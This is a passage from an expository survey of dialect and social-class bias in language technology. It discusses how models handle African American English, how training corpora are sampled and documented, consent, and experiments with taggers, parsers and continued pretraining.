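*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found the same preference in six open models, which favoured standard continuations even when the preceding text was in AAE. The preference was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody". The researchers weakened it without further training by adjusting the models' internal activity as they ran, so the models had learned more of the dialect than they normally used.

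A reply in standard English may be appropriate even when the user writes in African American English (AAE). Someone who asks in AAE for help with a tax form, for example, may want the answer in the language of the form. Changing AAE to standard English is more harmful when the user wants the dialect preserved, as in a film script or an interview transcript.

Models that attempt African American English (AAE) often write it badly. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) used interviews and tweets to establish where native speakers use features such as "ain't". They then asked three models to write in AAE and compared the output with native speakers' usage. The models' texts also repeated stereotypes about African Americans.

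*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini on 100 excerpts from recorded conversations. The models had to identify five grammatical features of African American English (AAE) and then write the next turn of the conversation. Doing well on the first task did not reliably mean doing well on the second. These newer models may recognise AAE better than their predecessors, but the experiments provide no evidence that better recognition leads them to produce natural AAE.

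### Social class in film and television

Researchers rarely test for social class, partly because texts rarely come with information about the writer's income or parents' occupations. In *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by collecting 95,000 utterances by fictional characters from 19 British and American films and series, including *The Wire*, *Downton Abbey* and *Trainspotting*. They labelled each production by its main characters' class, ethnicity and variety of English.

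The first test compared transcripts from three speech recognition systems with the subtitles. In the American shows, the systems made fewer errors when the characters were white or of higher class.

One study tested language models by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. It concludes that lower social class leads to higher perplexity, but its averages for American shows do not follow that pattern consistently.

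| Main characters | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Black, lower class | 329 |
| Black, middle and upper class | 260 |
| White, lower class | 275 |
| White, lower and middle class | 343 |
| White, middle class | 229 |
| White, middle and upper class | 206 |
| White, upper class | 302 |

The model predicted the dialogue of upper-class white characters less well than that of lower-class white characters. At least four of the seven rows each depend on a single series. The only series about upper-class white Americans is *Arrested Development*, a comedy whose jokes might be hard to predict whoever told them. With so few shows, the effect of class is impossible to separate from the effects of genre, plot and scriptwriter.

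The third test used four popular grammar correctors. Some corrections changed the meaning. "Off the skag", Scottish slang for being off heroin, became "off the grid", and "We be dope" became "We will be happy". Cercas Curry and colleagues report that the programs corrected lower-class speech more often. However, they describe plotting the number of corrected utterances, and their collection has 24,048 utterances from lower-class shows and only 10,076 from upper-class ones. A program that treated both classes alike would therefore also correct more lower-class utterances.

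Scripted dialogue has other limits as evidence about real people. Professional writers compose it, so it reflects how they think a class speaks. The labels apply to whole shows, so a judge in *The Wire* counts as the same class as a drug dealer. Cercas Curry and colleagues could not separate the characters' lines, but they expect that doing so would strengthen their results. They also cite research that found important similarities between television dialogue and natural conversation. The speech results could still partly reflect music and street noise, which vary from show to show. The language models date from 2023, so the study cannot show whether newer ones treat class differently.

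### Whose words do the models choose?

In a 2021 University of Copenhagen study, Zhang and colleagues compared language models' guesses for missing words with people's. The models best matched white men under 40 with fewer years of education, according to Technology Networks' *AI Predictions Biased Towards White Men Under 40*. If news text had shaped the models' style, their word choices should have resembled those of middle-aged graduates instead.

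The results for race and sex match the critics' description of the newsroom, but those for age and education do not. The exact ranking is uncertain because some of the groups were very small, but it does not support the idea that these models write like journalists.

Anders Søgaard, the study's lead researcher, suggested that models learn largely from social media and Wikipedia, and that young white men write more of that text than anyone else. The article calls this explanation an educated guess. If he is right, selection bias is still the cause, but the overrepresented writers are people who write on those sites rather than reporters.

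There is little evidence on age in later models, and it concerns ratings more than language. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) compared GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings of offensiveness and politeness with those of human raters. It found differences by age and race, and the models' ratings were closer to those of white raters than to those of Black raters.

### Causes other than news

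News-like text could still explain part of the gap in understanding. Copy editors remove double negatives, the construction that most strongly triggered standard replies. But editors of encyclopedias and textbooks remove them too, and developers also train models on their text. Researchers could test the effect of news directly by pretraining two models on equal amounts of text, one with news and one without, and comparing them on ReDial.

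Yang's experiments suggest that part of the problem begins in pretraining. For nine models that had received no later training, AAE questions were about 1.75 times as surprising as the standard versions. Yang also ruled out a simpler explanation, that the gap comes from how models split text into short pieces before processing it. AAE words break into slightly more pieces, but when Yang fed nine models the questions letter by letter, the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four.

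A shortage of African American English (AAE) in the training corpus explains a model's poor understanding of the dialect more easily than it explains prejudice. Limited exposure to a dialect would not obviously lead a model to associate it with laziness. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the stereotypes come from text on the web, such as parodies of Black speech. Changing the amount of news in the corpus would make little difference to these stereotypes.

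Abdullah and Orji think that unfamiliarity contributes to prejudice too, because the varieties their models predicted least well also attracted the most negative adjectives. The correlation is 0.92, but it is based on only four varieties, and with so few, a correlation that strong would arise by chance more than 5% of the time.

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on human ratings of its answers, often with a reward model, a program that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. If the raters dislike dialect, this training could teach the model to avoid it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study in which reward models were 4 per cent less accurate on African American language. In Yang's results, ten reward models on average scored programming questions slightly higher in standard English and planning questions slightly higher in African American English.

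Training on human feedback does not seem to create the prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues measured, since GPT-2 had it without any such training. They compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. GPT-3.5's open stereotypes were weaker and more favourable, but its hidden ones were not significantly different. They also claim in their discussion that such training strengthens hidden prejudice, but this comparison does not establish that.

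Cercas Curry and colleagues used the film and television data to test Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, a version of the same model with further training as an assistant. Zephyr's perplexity was higher for every class, by 36 to 47 per cent. Assistant training apparently made all scripted conversation harder for the model to predict, with only slightly different effects by class.

Companies can also instruct a chatbot to write formally, which could explain why it replies to AAE in standard English. Running the same model with and without the instruction would show how much of this tendency the instruction explains. But the instruction cannot explain the associations in GPT-2, because Hofmann and colleagues gave that model only a sentence to complete.

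## What a broader corpus should contain and how it is collected

Critics of newswire want training text from a wider range of people, which leaves open whose text to include and how much. Corpus linguists have argued for decades over the same problem, which they call representativeness. Sinclair (2004), in *Corpus and Text*, calls the notion unsteady but unavoidable.

### Representative of what?

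*The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2025) defines a variety of language as a population of texts set apart by outside circumstances: the background of the people who produce them (dialect), the occasion (register) and the period. All of English is a variety, and so are twentieth-century Scottish novels by women. A corpus is a sample from a variety, and a model trained on it is a model of that variety, even if nobody chose it. On this view, the Wall Street Journal treebank is a good sample of American financial journalism in 1989, and the mistake was to treat it as a sample of English as a whole.

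"Representative" means little until someone says what the corpus should represent, as Trott also points out in *What "language" is a language model a model of?* A corpus builder could aim to represent everyone who speaks a language, all the text they produce, or the people who will use a particular system. Suppose speakers of a dialect make up 2 per cent of a country's population but publish little online. Many of them live in one city, whose housing office wants a program to sort its messages.

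| Target | The dialect group's share | Words in a corpus of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| All speakers | 2% | 2 million |
| All text online | 0.5% | 0.5 million |
| People who write to the housing office | 10% | 10 million |

Sampling all speakers would produce an unbalanced corpus, although it sounds the most democratic method. Biber (1993), in *Representativeness in Corpus Design*, estimated that a proportional sample of what people say and write would be about 90 per cent conversation. Laws, textbooks and newspapers, which few people write and many read, would almost disappear. Sampling all text instead favours prolific writers. Someone who posts every day for three years counts about a thousand times as much as someone who posts once.

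To avoid a performance gap, a corpus should ideally match the system's users, because they are the people who encounter its errors. But a general-purpose chatbot has no fixed set of users, and current users are a poor guide to future ones because people tend to abandon a system that works badly for them. The chatbot's developers therefore need enough text from every major dialect and register for the model to learn from.

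This is close to Biber's own position. He judged a corpus by how much of a population's linguistic variation it includes, and did not require its parts to be in proportion. He advised builders to divide the population into kinds of text, sample each kind, analyse a pilot corpus and then revise the plan. Váradi, in *Corpus Linguistics*, criticises Biber's notion of representativeness. The averages of a sample built this way do not match the population's, so a pollster would not call it representative. This mismatch matters little for a tagger, which mainly needs enough examples of each construction, but it matters more for a language model, which also learns how common each construction is.

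*Unit 2 Representativeness, balance and sampling*, a textbook chapter, recommends choosing texts by external facts, such as who wrote them and where, rather than by the language they contain. Jørgensen and colleagues instead picked out AAE tweets by their spelling, so their sample could not show how often AAE speakers use those spellings. Quality filters that judge a page by its wording also go against this recommendation.

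### Dividing 100 million words

Proportional sampling is a much greater problem for treebanks than for pretraining corpora, because treebanks are much smaller. If a group makes up 2 per cent of speakers, a proportional corpus of 100 million words would include 2 million from that group, about twice the size of the Penn Treebank's news portion. A word that the group uses once in 20,000 words would occur about 100 times in that sample. In a hand-annotated treebank of one million words, the group would get only 20,000 words, and the same word would occur about once.

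Equal sampling gives the group 50 million words and everyone else 50 million. To compare the two methods, suppose that more of a group's own text would prevent some errors, and that the rate of these avoidable errors halves whenever the amount of that text doubles. In this example, the rate is 10 per cent divided by the group's word count in millions.

| Sampling | Words from the group | Words from everyone else | Group's avoidable errors | Everyone else's | Average for all speakers |
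|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2 million | 98 million | 5.0% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Equal | 50 million | 50 million | 0.2% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| By square root of share | 12.5 million | 87.5 million | 0.8% | 0.11% | 0.13% |

Equal sampling removes the gap but doubles everyone else's avoidable errors, so the average stays the same. The average is lowest under a compromise that makes each group's word count proportional to the square root of its share of the population. Rolf and colleagues' formula gives the same allocation under this assumption.

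Equal sampling also requires finding 48 million more words from a small group. If its members use the dialect mainly in conversation, at about 9,000 words an hour, that means collecting and transcribing more than 5,300 hours of recordings.

The result of equal sampling also depends on how the builder divides people. If the builder counts northern and southern speakers of the dialect as separate groups, the dialect's share rises from a half to two-thirds. If the builder divides people by two sexes, four age bands, five regions and three classes, and their texts by six registers, there are 720 combinations with about 139,000 words each. Many would be very hard to fill, which is the practical part of Plank's objection that nobody can annotate every combination.

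In a preprint, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) suggest a way to make up for missing combinations of dialect and text type. If no one has collected emails in a dialect, developers could train a model on other texts in that dialect together with emails by other people. They also suggest giving more weight in training to the language of disadvantaged groups. They report no experiment testing either proposal.

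### A field that started with social media

Plank's thought experiment, in which the field starts over today with social media as its standard, is a useful check on the case against newswire. If the first large treebank had consisted of tweets, taggers would handle "finna" well but have trouble with "Mr. Vinken". Critics might well have accused the field of neglecting older people and called for more newspaper text, since American Twitter users in the early 2010s were younger than the general population.

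Wikipedia would have been a biased choice too. According to figures Plank cites from its parent organisation, most contributors were single men aged 18 to 30. Plank concludes that unbiased data is impossible to find and that researchers should "try to collect enough biased data". But this works only if the biases differ. Adding Reddit posts to Wikipedia, for instance, adds more text from young men.

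### Web text and customer reviews

The simplest way to broaden a treebank is to annotate more kinds of text. The English Web Treebank, which the Linguistic Data Consortium released in 2012, has about 255,000 words of blogs, newsgroup posts, emails, reviews and answers from a question-and-answer site. Its annotation follows the Penn Treebank style, so a parser can train on it and Wall Street Journal text together.

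Little is known about most of the people whose writing is in the treebank. Its emails come from staff at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and a US regulator made them public during an investigation. Office workers at one company are not a much broader group than journalists at one newspaper. But the treebank does add informal, unedited writing, and much of the drop in accuracy outside newswire occurs on informal writing, whoever wrote it. A bigger limitation is that the treebank is only about a quarter the size of the Journal portion of the Penn Treebank.

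The Trustpilot corpus, the source of the reviews in Hovy and Søgaard's age experiment, includes details about the reviewers. *User review sites as a resource for large-scale sociolinguistic studies* (Hovy, Johannsen and Søgaard) presents it as a remedy for the small samples in traditional studies of language and society and for social media's usual lack of reliable information about writers. *Cross-lingual syntactic variation over age and gender* (Johannsen, Hovy and Søgaard, 2015) describes a collection that covers 24 countries and 13 languages. The 17 largest national sets have almost five million users.

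Most of these users revealed little about themselves. The researchers used people's public profiles and guessed missing genders from first names, which on average doubled the number of users with a gender label. The table shows how much they knew about users in three countries.

| Country | Users | Age known | Gender known | Place known | All three known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1,424,000 | 7% | 62% | 5% | 4% |
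| Denmark | 671,000 | 23% | 87% | 17% | 16% |
| United States | 648,000 | 8% | 59% | 7% | 4% |

About 107,000 users in Denmark give their age, gender and location, compared with about 57,000 in Britain, although Britain has more than twice as many users overall. Hovy and Søgaard report that reviewers in countries with many users are representative of the population in all three respects. But only 7 per cent of British users gave a birth year, so age can be checked only for them, and they may differ from the rest. The profiles also have no fields for class, education or ethnicity.

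Even a representative set of reviewers may produce unrepresentative text. Johannsen and colleagues found that younger users wrote more than older ones and women more than men, and they had to adjust their statistics for this. The corpus is still one of the few that allow a fair test between age groups.

### Interviews with AAE speakers

Linguists at the University of Oregon publish the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL). It contains recordings and transcripts of more than 220 interviews with AAE speakers born between 1888 and 2005, from places that include Washington, D.C.; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, North Carolina. Because the interviewers spoke to these people directly, far more is known about them than about the people who wrote the AAE-like tweets that Blodgett and colleagues selected using census data.

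But the interviews cover few kinds of situations. People often move towards standard language when a stranger records them, and they text differently from how they answer an interviewer. Transcribers also decide how to spell what they hear, so a tagger can learn the dialect's grammar from the transcripts but not its online spelling, as happened in the Norwegian experiments. Still, transcripts provide real uses of "be" for repeated actions, whereas much of the AAE in web corpora consists of lyrics, advertisements and imitations.

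CORAAL's licence forbids commercial use, so a company cannot simply add it to a product's training text. The speakers' consent is limited even for research, because the oldest interviews date from the 1960s, when no one could have agreed to the training of a language model.

### English around the world

The International Corpus of English samples national varieties in a more controlled way. Each country's team follows a common plan, collecting a million words in 500 texts of about 2,000 words each, 60 per cent of them speech. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, describes the corpus as covering 12 national or regional varieties and uses it to look for disparities in model performance between them.

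The plan admits only adults who were educated in English. This keeps schooling roughly constant, so differences between the Indian and British texts are less likely to reflect differences in schooling. But it also leaves out people with little formal education, and education was one of the two characteristics that most clearly set journalists apart from the public. The corpus could therefore contain almost nothing from working-class speakers.

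The Corpus of Global Language Use, which the linguist Jonathan Dunn described in 2020, contains far more text but was collected with far less control. It has 423 billion words from Common Crawl in 148 languages and 158 countries. Text is assigned to a country by its web address, so a page on a site ending in ".ng" counts as Nigerian. This method is consistent and cheap, but it identifies where a website was registered rather than where the author grew up, and it gives no information about the author's age or class. Dunn compared the amount of text from each country with its population to show which countries' populations the web represents poorly.

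### Volunteers

Mozilla has run Common Voice, a collection of recorded speech, since 2017. Volunteers read sentences aloud on a website and check other people's recordings, and they can choose to give their age, gender and accent. It has tens of thousands of hours of speech in more than 100 languages, and Mozilla puts the main corpus in the public domain.

Mozilla's recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud give speech recognition systems accents that broadcasters' recordings lack. They contain very little dialect grammar, because a speaker of African American English who reads a standard sentence aloud produces standard grammar. Mozilla has since started collecting spontaneous answers to questions, which avoids this problem. Volunteers need an internet connection, spare time and an interest in the project, so they are unlikely to be typical of their language community.

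Speech corpora often record less about their speakers than their purpose requires. *Right the docs* (2023) audited the documentation of nine voice datasets, including Mozilla's. Only two described speakers' accents, and only one described their nationalities. None recorded occupations in the dataset itself, though the paper for one dataset gave an overview of them. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026), another audit, examines whether speakers could describe their own gender or had to choose from a list. The Trustpilot method guesses gender from names without asking people.

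Masakhane, a network of African researchers founded in 2019, goes further by having speakers of the languages do the research. For its 2021 dataset, MasakhaNER, members marked the names in text from ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin, with about 3,000 sentences for most languages. A later version covers 20 languages. Native speakers can avoid labelling mistakes that outsiders would make, and the work trains local researchers who can extend it.

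Masakhane broadened the range of languages, annotators and researchers, but not the type of author, because the sentences came from news. News was a reasonable choice for languages in which news sites provide much of the available digital text, and it includes local names. But a corpus built this way can miss how people write to each other.

### Openly licensed text

Two large corpora contain only text that anyone may legally reuse. The Common Pile, which the research group EleutherAI and its partners released in 2025, has 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, government documents, old books and transcripts of openly licensed videos. Common Corpus, which the French company Pleias released in 2024, has about 2 trillion tokens. Both were a response to disputes about training on copyrighted work.

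Choosing text by its licence also affects whose writing a corpus contains. Most countries give writers copyright automatically, and few people attach an open licence to a restaurant review or a message to a friend. Those who openly license their writing are often academics, programmers and Wikipedia contributors. Governments also release text written by civil servants, and books whose copyright has expired are mostly by authors who died long ago. The language in such a corpus could easily be more formal, more educated and older than that of the web as a whole.

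Researchers can count the sources in an open corpus, test it for missing dialects and publish a corrected version, none of which they can do with a company's private corpus. An open licence settles only copyright, however, and a video's owner can license a transcript without asking everyone who speaks in it.

### Consent and privacy

Researchers disagree about what responsible collection requires, and Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021) argue that the legal and ethical principles can conflict. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) describes two collections that handled consent differently.

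Bender and Friedman describe two datasets. The first contains about 19,000 tweets from more than 1,500 accounts, collected for research on hate speech. The collectors searched for contentious terms and did not contact the writers, so the writers' age and ethnicity are largely guesswork. About 23 per cent of the tweets concern an Australian cooking show. The second contains 49 video interviews with staff of the international criminal tribunal for Rwanda. The interviewees could review their recordings and remove mistakes or confidential material. They removed two words from 50 to 60 hours of interviews, although one interview and part of another were sealed when Bender and Friedman wrote.

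The interviews suggest that asking permission need not greatly reduce the amount of text collected. But the speakers were judges, lawyers and other professionals who wanted a wide audience, and the method would be slow at the scale of a pretraining corpus. A consent requirement can also make a corpus narrower, if people who distrust institutions are less likely to agree.

Information about authors creates a privacy risk, because a birth year, a gender and the name of a small town may be enough to identify someone. European data protection law especially restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, which researchers need to test for a racial gap. Bender and Friedman recommend asking for permission and, where necessary, publishing ranges instead of exact values.

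Private writing is the hardest case because public corpora lack it more than any other register, and it is the writing people most expect to keep to themselves. Plank argues for using "fortuitous data", her term for by-products of other activities, such as web links, disagreements between annotators and keystroke logs. She suggests that logging software built into phones could be an immense resource. Such software would record nearly everyone's everyday writing, but also their passwords and the messages they decided not to send.

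### Deleted posts and abuse

Twitter's rules encouraged researchers to share the identification numbers of tweets instead of the text. Anyone who wanted a corpus had to download the tweets again, and deleted ones were no longer available. This respected the wishes of people who had deleted their tweets, although deletion has no effect on a model already trained on them. It also meant that two teams could test their programs on different versions of the same corpus. After the company ended free access for researchers in 2023, many such corpora became impractical to rebuild.

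Adding informal text to a corpus usually adds abuse as well. Grieve and colleagues warn that abusive or promotional posts may dominate a social media corpus, even when the developer wants conversation or information. Filtering out offensive words is a poor solution, since the word list used for C4 removed text in African American English at several times the average rate. Sampling by type of post avoids some of this damage but takes more work.

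In their preprint, Grieve and colleagues also argue that a broader corpus would reduce stereotypes because it would let groups portray themselves. This is plausible for groups that are written about mostly by outsiders. But the researchers concede that a socially balanced corpus of English would still contain racist text, and that a model trained on it could reproduce racist views.

### Communities that refuse

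Some communities do not want outsiders to collect their language. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered about 300 hours of labelled speech from roughly 2,500 volunteers in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition and declined to give them to outside companies. Its licence permits only uses that benefit Māori. The broadcaster did not want companies to sell the language back to the people who had preserved it, after schools had punished earlier generations for speaking it.

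Refusal may leave speakers with worse versions of commercial products that some of them may want. Individual consent isn't enough, because a volunteer who donates a recording can't consent for everyone who speaks the language. Speakers of AAE have similar reasons for caution, but no body that could refuse for them. Better recognition of the dialect could help them use chatbots, but it could also help employers or the police monitor them. Te Hiku's example suggests that a community's own institutions should collect the text and set the terms.

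### Data statements

A developer can judge whether a corpus suits a group of users only if its makers recorded where the text came from. Bender and Friedman proposed that every language dataset come with a data statement, a structured description of its texts and the people behind them. The table applies their main headings to the Journal portion of the Penn Treebank.

| Heading | The Journal treebank |
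|---|---|
| Why these texts | 2,499 stories from an archive of 98,732 that a publisher could supply digitally |
| Language variety | edited American English |
| Speakers (here, writers) | journalists; 96 women and 283 men identified from 886 bylines; no data on age, race or class |
| Annotators | trained staff who corrected a program's output |
| Situation | 1989; written and edited for newspaper readers |
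| Text characteristics | news reports, largely about business |

The full statement also covers recording quality, any other relevant details and the statements of older datasets that the new one includes. A short version of 60 to 100 words goes into papers that use the data. If the makers do not know something, they should say so in the statement. Developers can then see that nobody has checked the corpus for a particular group.

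Bender and Friedman use an invented case to show the benefit of data statements. A hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts a program that a hospital in the American Midwest built to detect disease outbreaks from tweets. The program performs badly in Abuja because its language identifier, which was trained only on highly edited American and British English, discards most of the local tweets as "not English". A data statement for the identifier would have allowed the Nigerian hospital's staff to notice the mismatch before installing the program, though they would still have needed a better identifier.

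In *Data Statements*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) report testing the data statement format at a 2020 workshop, where 38 practitioners from 16 countries brought 29 datasets, and revising it in response. UW Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024) sets out a third version. For speech, *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) adds questions such as whether speakers switch between languages and how the dataset's makers identified dialect groups.

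*From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 publications on documenting datasets, describes adoption of documentation practices as stagnant. It cites an analysis of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets, which found that the most popular datasets generally had completed descriptions but the vast majority of all datasets did not. Even where a description existed, details about social context were brief or missing. One reason the review gives for the stagnation is that documentation tools leave the work to individuals without support from their organisations.

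Scientific papers in general describe the people who prepare data even less often. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) found that 3.56 per cent of the papers it sampled described the annotators and 3.91 per cent described the people who collected the data.

The closest thing to a general requirement in language technology is one question on a submission checklist. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body, asks authors whether they documented the "demographic groups represented" in their data. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), conferences began publishing the completed checklists with accepted papers that year. Authors may still leave the question blank, as they did in one 2026 example of ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP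 Checklist* (2026), though some papers have no dataset to describe.

Making data statements compulsory could backfire. In 2018, Bender and Friedman imagined the ACL proposing such a requirement in 2026 and adopting it two years later. In their scenario, reviewers then reject papers from institutions with less experience of the format, and other researchers stop making new datasets because it is easier to reuse an old one and copy its statement. Bender and Friedman therefore recommended mentoring and widespread voluntary use before any standard.

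Web-scale corpora are hard to document. California now requires developers to publish documentation on the general composition and origin of a generative model's training data, but a company can describe a corpus in general terms without mentioning its authors' age, class or dialect. For most web pages, the company could not supply those details anyway. Common Crawl contains more than a billion pages, and Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues judge that documenting each one would take too much work to be feasible.

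## Whether broader corpora close the gap

The last premise of the case against newswire is that training text from a wider range of people would narrow the performance gap. Testing this requires changing the training text and then measuring accuracy for the group that newswire served badly. Worldwide articles clearly helped with names, and a model of AAE vocabulary helped with language identification. The results for taggers, parsers and language models are more mixed.

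### A tagger for AAE-like text

Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard compared existing taggers in 2015, then built their own in *Learning a POS tagger for AAVE-like language* (2016). They tested it on 374 sentences of tweets from the southeastern United States, 509 of lyrics by Black hip-hop artists and 528 of subtitles from *The Wire*. Two linguists with experience of the dialect had labelled the sentences. The table gives the percentage of words tagged correctly.

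| Tagger | Tweets | Lyrics | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, trained on newswire | 61.4 | 77.7 | 83.7 |
| New tagger, trained on 1,827 labelled tweets | 75.0 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| The same, with word groups learned from many unlabelled tweets | 79.0 | 85.0 | 88.4 |
| The same, with word representations learned from AAE-like text | 78.8 | 85.2 | 89.0 |
| The same, with 100 AAE-like examples labelled from dictionaries | 83.0 | 85.2 | 89.0 |

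Accuracy on the tweets rose by 21.6 points, and most of the gain came from tweets in general. The new program, trained on 1,827 labelled tweets from a roughly random United States sample, scored 13.6 points higher than Stanford's tagger. Grouping words that occur in similar contexts added another 4.0. Text chosen for its likeness to AAE added the last 4.0, less than a fifth of the total, and the dictionary-labelled examples added nothing on lyrics or subtitles. The division is not exact, because a random sample of tweets includes some by AAE speakers.

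The dictionary-labelled examples needed no annotator. The team collected each word's possible tags from Wiktionary, Urban Dictionary, a glossary of musicians' slang and a list of African-American names. In their example, "hooch" (chewing tobacco) had five possible tags: noun, verb, adjective, pronoun and adverb. During training, the program accepts any of the five as correct and adjusts its weights only when it predicts a tag outside the list, such as "particle". The program learns very little from a word with five tags, but a respelling such as "dat" may have only one or two.

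Most of the improvement was in words that did not appear in the labelled tweets. On the southeastern tweets, accuracy on such words rose from 48 per cent with the basic version of the new tagger to 78 per cent with the final one. This fits the earlier explanation that gaps arise from missing words. But Jørgensen and colleagues had no matching test sentences by other Americans, so they could measure the gain for AAE-like text but not the size of the gap.

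### Parsing tweets in two dialects

Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor (2018) measured the gap in *Twitter Universal Dependency Parsing for African-American and Mainstream American English*. They annotated 250 AAE-like and 250 white-aligned tweets, about 3,000 words of each. They trained their parsers on the English Universal Dependencies treebank, which is mostly web text and so already broader than the Wall Street Journal.

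A parser of this kind relies on part-of-speech tags from a separate tagger. The table shows how often one parser, UDPipe, found both the right governing word and the right relation.

| Version of UDPipe | AAE-like tweets | White-aligned tweets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tags from a tagger trained on the treebank | 43.0 | 57.0 | 14.0 |
| With tags from the Twitter tagger ARK | 50.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
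| With ARK and word representations learned from tweets | 54.1 | 62.5 | 8.4 |
| With ARK, the word representations and rule-made training sentences | 59.9 | 68.1 | 8.2 |

The web treebank alone left a gap of 14 points. Switching to the ARK tagger, which scored almost equally on the two dialects in the 2015 comparison, removed more than half of it. Nearly all the improvement was on the AAE-like tweets. Of 80 respelled words such as "dhat" and "ova", the parser analysed 13 correctly with the treebank's tagger and 49 with ARK. ARK's tags are also simpler, so its Twitter training may not be the only reason for the improvement.

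The other two additions helped both groups but did not bring the gap below 5.9 points. Blodgett and colleagues suggest that the parser learned Twitter's vocabulary and conventions from these additions, which was enough for sentences with standard grammar, but that AAE grammar continued to cause errors. The widening from 5.9 to 8.2 points is less certain than the earlier narrowing, because the standard error of each gap is at least 1.3 points. A second, more accurate parser had a gap of 8 to 12 points whatever the team added.

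A parser with a wider gap can still be better for the group it serves less well. The version with every addition had a wider gap than the one with ARK alone, but its word-level accuracy on AAE-like tweets was almost 10 percentage points higher. Someone who reads individual messages would choose that version, but someone comparing opinions between groups might prefer the smaller gap, because unequal errors can undercount one group's views.

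Annotated tweets produced the largest gain in the study. When the team added 250 of its own annotated tweets, about 3,000 words, to the treebank, the overall score rose from 58.6 to 70.3. Some of that gain probably came from learning how the annotators treated hashtags and usernames. The training tweets came from both groups, and the paper gives no separate scores for this version, so its effect on the gap is unknown.

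### Adding regional text to a language model

Developers can adapt a finished language model to a dialect by continuing its pretraining on a new corpus. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, did this for Québec French with nine open models. Each experiment used 30 million tokens, about 1/200,000 of the Olmo 3 corpus. In the main test, the models chose the meaning of each of 4,633 regional expressions from ten options.

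The weakest models gained the most from the formal part of the corpus (books, Wikipedia articles and news). CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, improved from 27.5 to 35.7 points out of 100. The two models that scored highest before the extra training lost 1.4 and 2.2 points. The training adjusted only a small set of added weights in each of the nine models, so the experiment may understate what the stronger ones could learn.

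Training only on informal text (forum posts, social media, comments and transcribed speech) mostly did harm, lowering the scores of eight models on Québec expressions, although critics of newswire would expect such text to help. Books did help, as CroissantLLM scored 33.7 after training on the full mixture and only 28.3 when Khan and colleagues left the books out. Doubling a half-formal, half-informal corpus to 60 million tokens added 0.1 points.

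In an earlier study of the same corpus, *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Khan, Saidani and colleagues (2025) date the books to 1800–1960. The test drew its expressions from collections of regional language, and old novels are likely to contain traditional idioms. A test of current slang might have favoured the forums. The result is therefore weak evidence against informal text in general, but it shows that recommending "more text from Québec" is too vague.

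After extra training on formal Québec text, CroissantLLM's score on yes-or-no questions about standard French passages fell from 56.2 to 37.7, although the 2025 study had reported "minimal regression" on standard French. The fall may overstate the model's loss of ability, because the test has only 178 questions, half with the answer "yes", and a model that always gave the same answer would score 33.3. Much of the fall could come from a new tendency to favour one answer. Replacing half of the mixed Québec corpus with standard French raised the score from 40.8 to 50.1, and the model kept its gains on regional expressions.

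In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) found a similar drawback in English. They continued pretraining three models on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, covering 18 varieties, and then trained the models to follow ordinary instructions. They tested the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks in standard English, and on a version of GLUE that *VALUE* (2022) rewrote in AAE using rules. The table compares the original models with those that completed both training stages.

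| Model | Standard English, before and after | AAE version, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4, 64.0 | 56.1, 65.6 | 12.3, −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9, 49.3 | 43.2, 43.8 | 9.7, 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8, 50.8 | 52.8, 43.7 | 10.0, 7.1 |

The gap narrowed in all three models, but only Qwen became clearly better at AAE. Llama's gap shrank mainly because its standard English got worse. Gemma got worse at both, losing 9 points in AAE and 12 in standard English.

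Even Qwen's improvement may owe little to the new corpus. Its AAE score fell to 50.3 after training on the varied English text and rose only with the instruction training. The benchmark comparison includes no model that had the instruction training without the corpus, so it cannot separate the two effects.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested training on AAE itself. The task was to choose between a standard and an AAE continuation of a tweet. Light further training with 7,000 pairs of tweets and translations made six models choose AAE 6 to 12 percentage points more often after an AAE opening, but they still did so only 42 to 54 per cent of the time. They became at most 2 points less likely to choose standard English after a standard opening.

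Adjusting the models' internal activity instead of training them raised the share by 18 to 24 points, so a shortage of text cannot fully explain their preference for standard English. But the adjustment still requires dialect text, because the researchers calculated it from the difference between the models' activity on AAE tweets and on standard translations, again using 7,000 pairs. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* notes that such resources for AAE are still scarce.

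### Rewriting the input and roughening the training text

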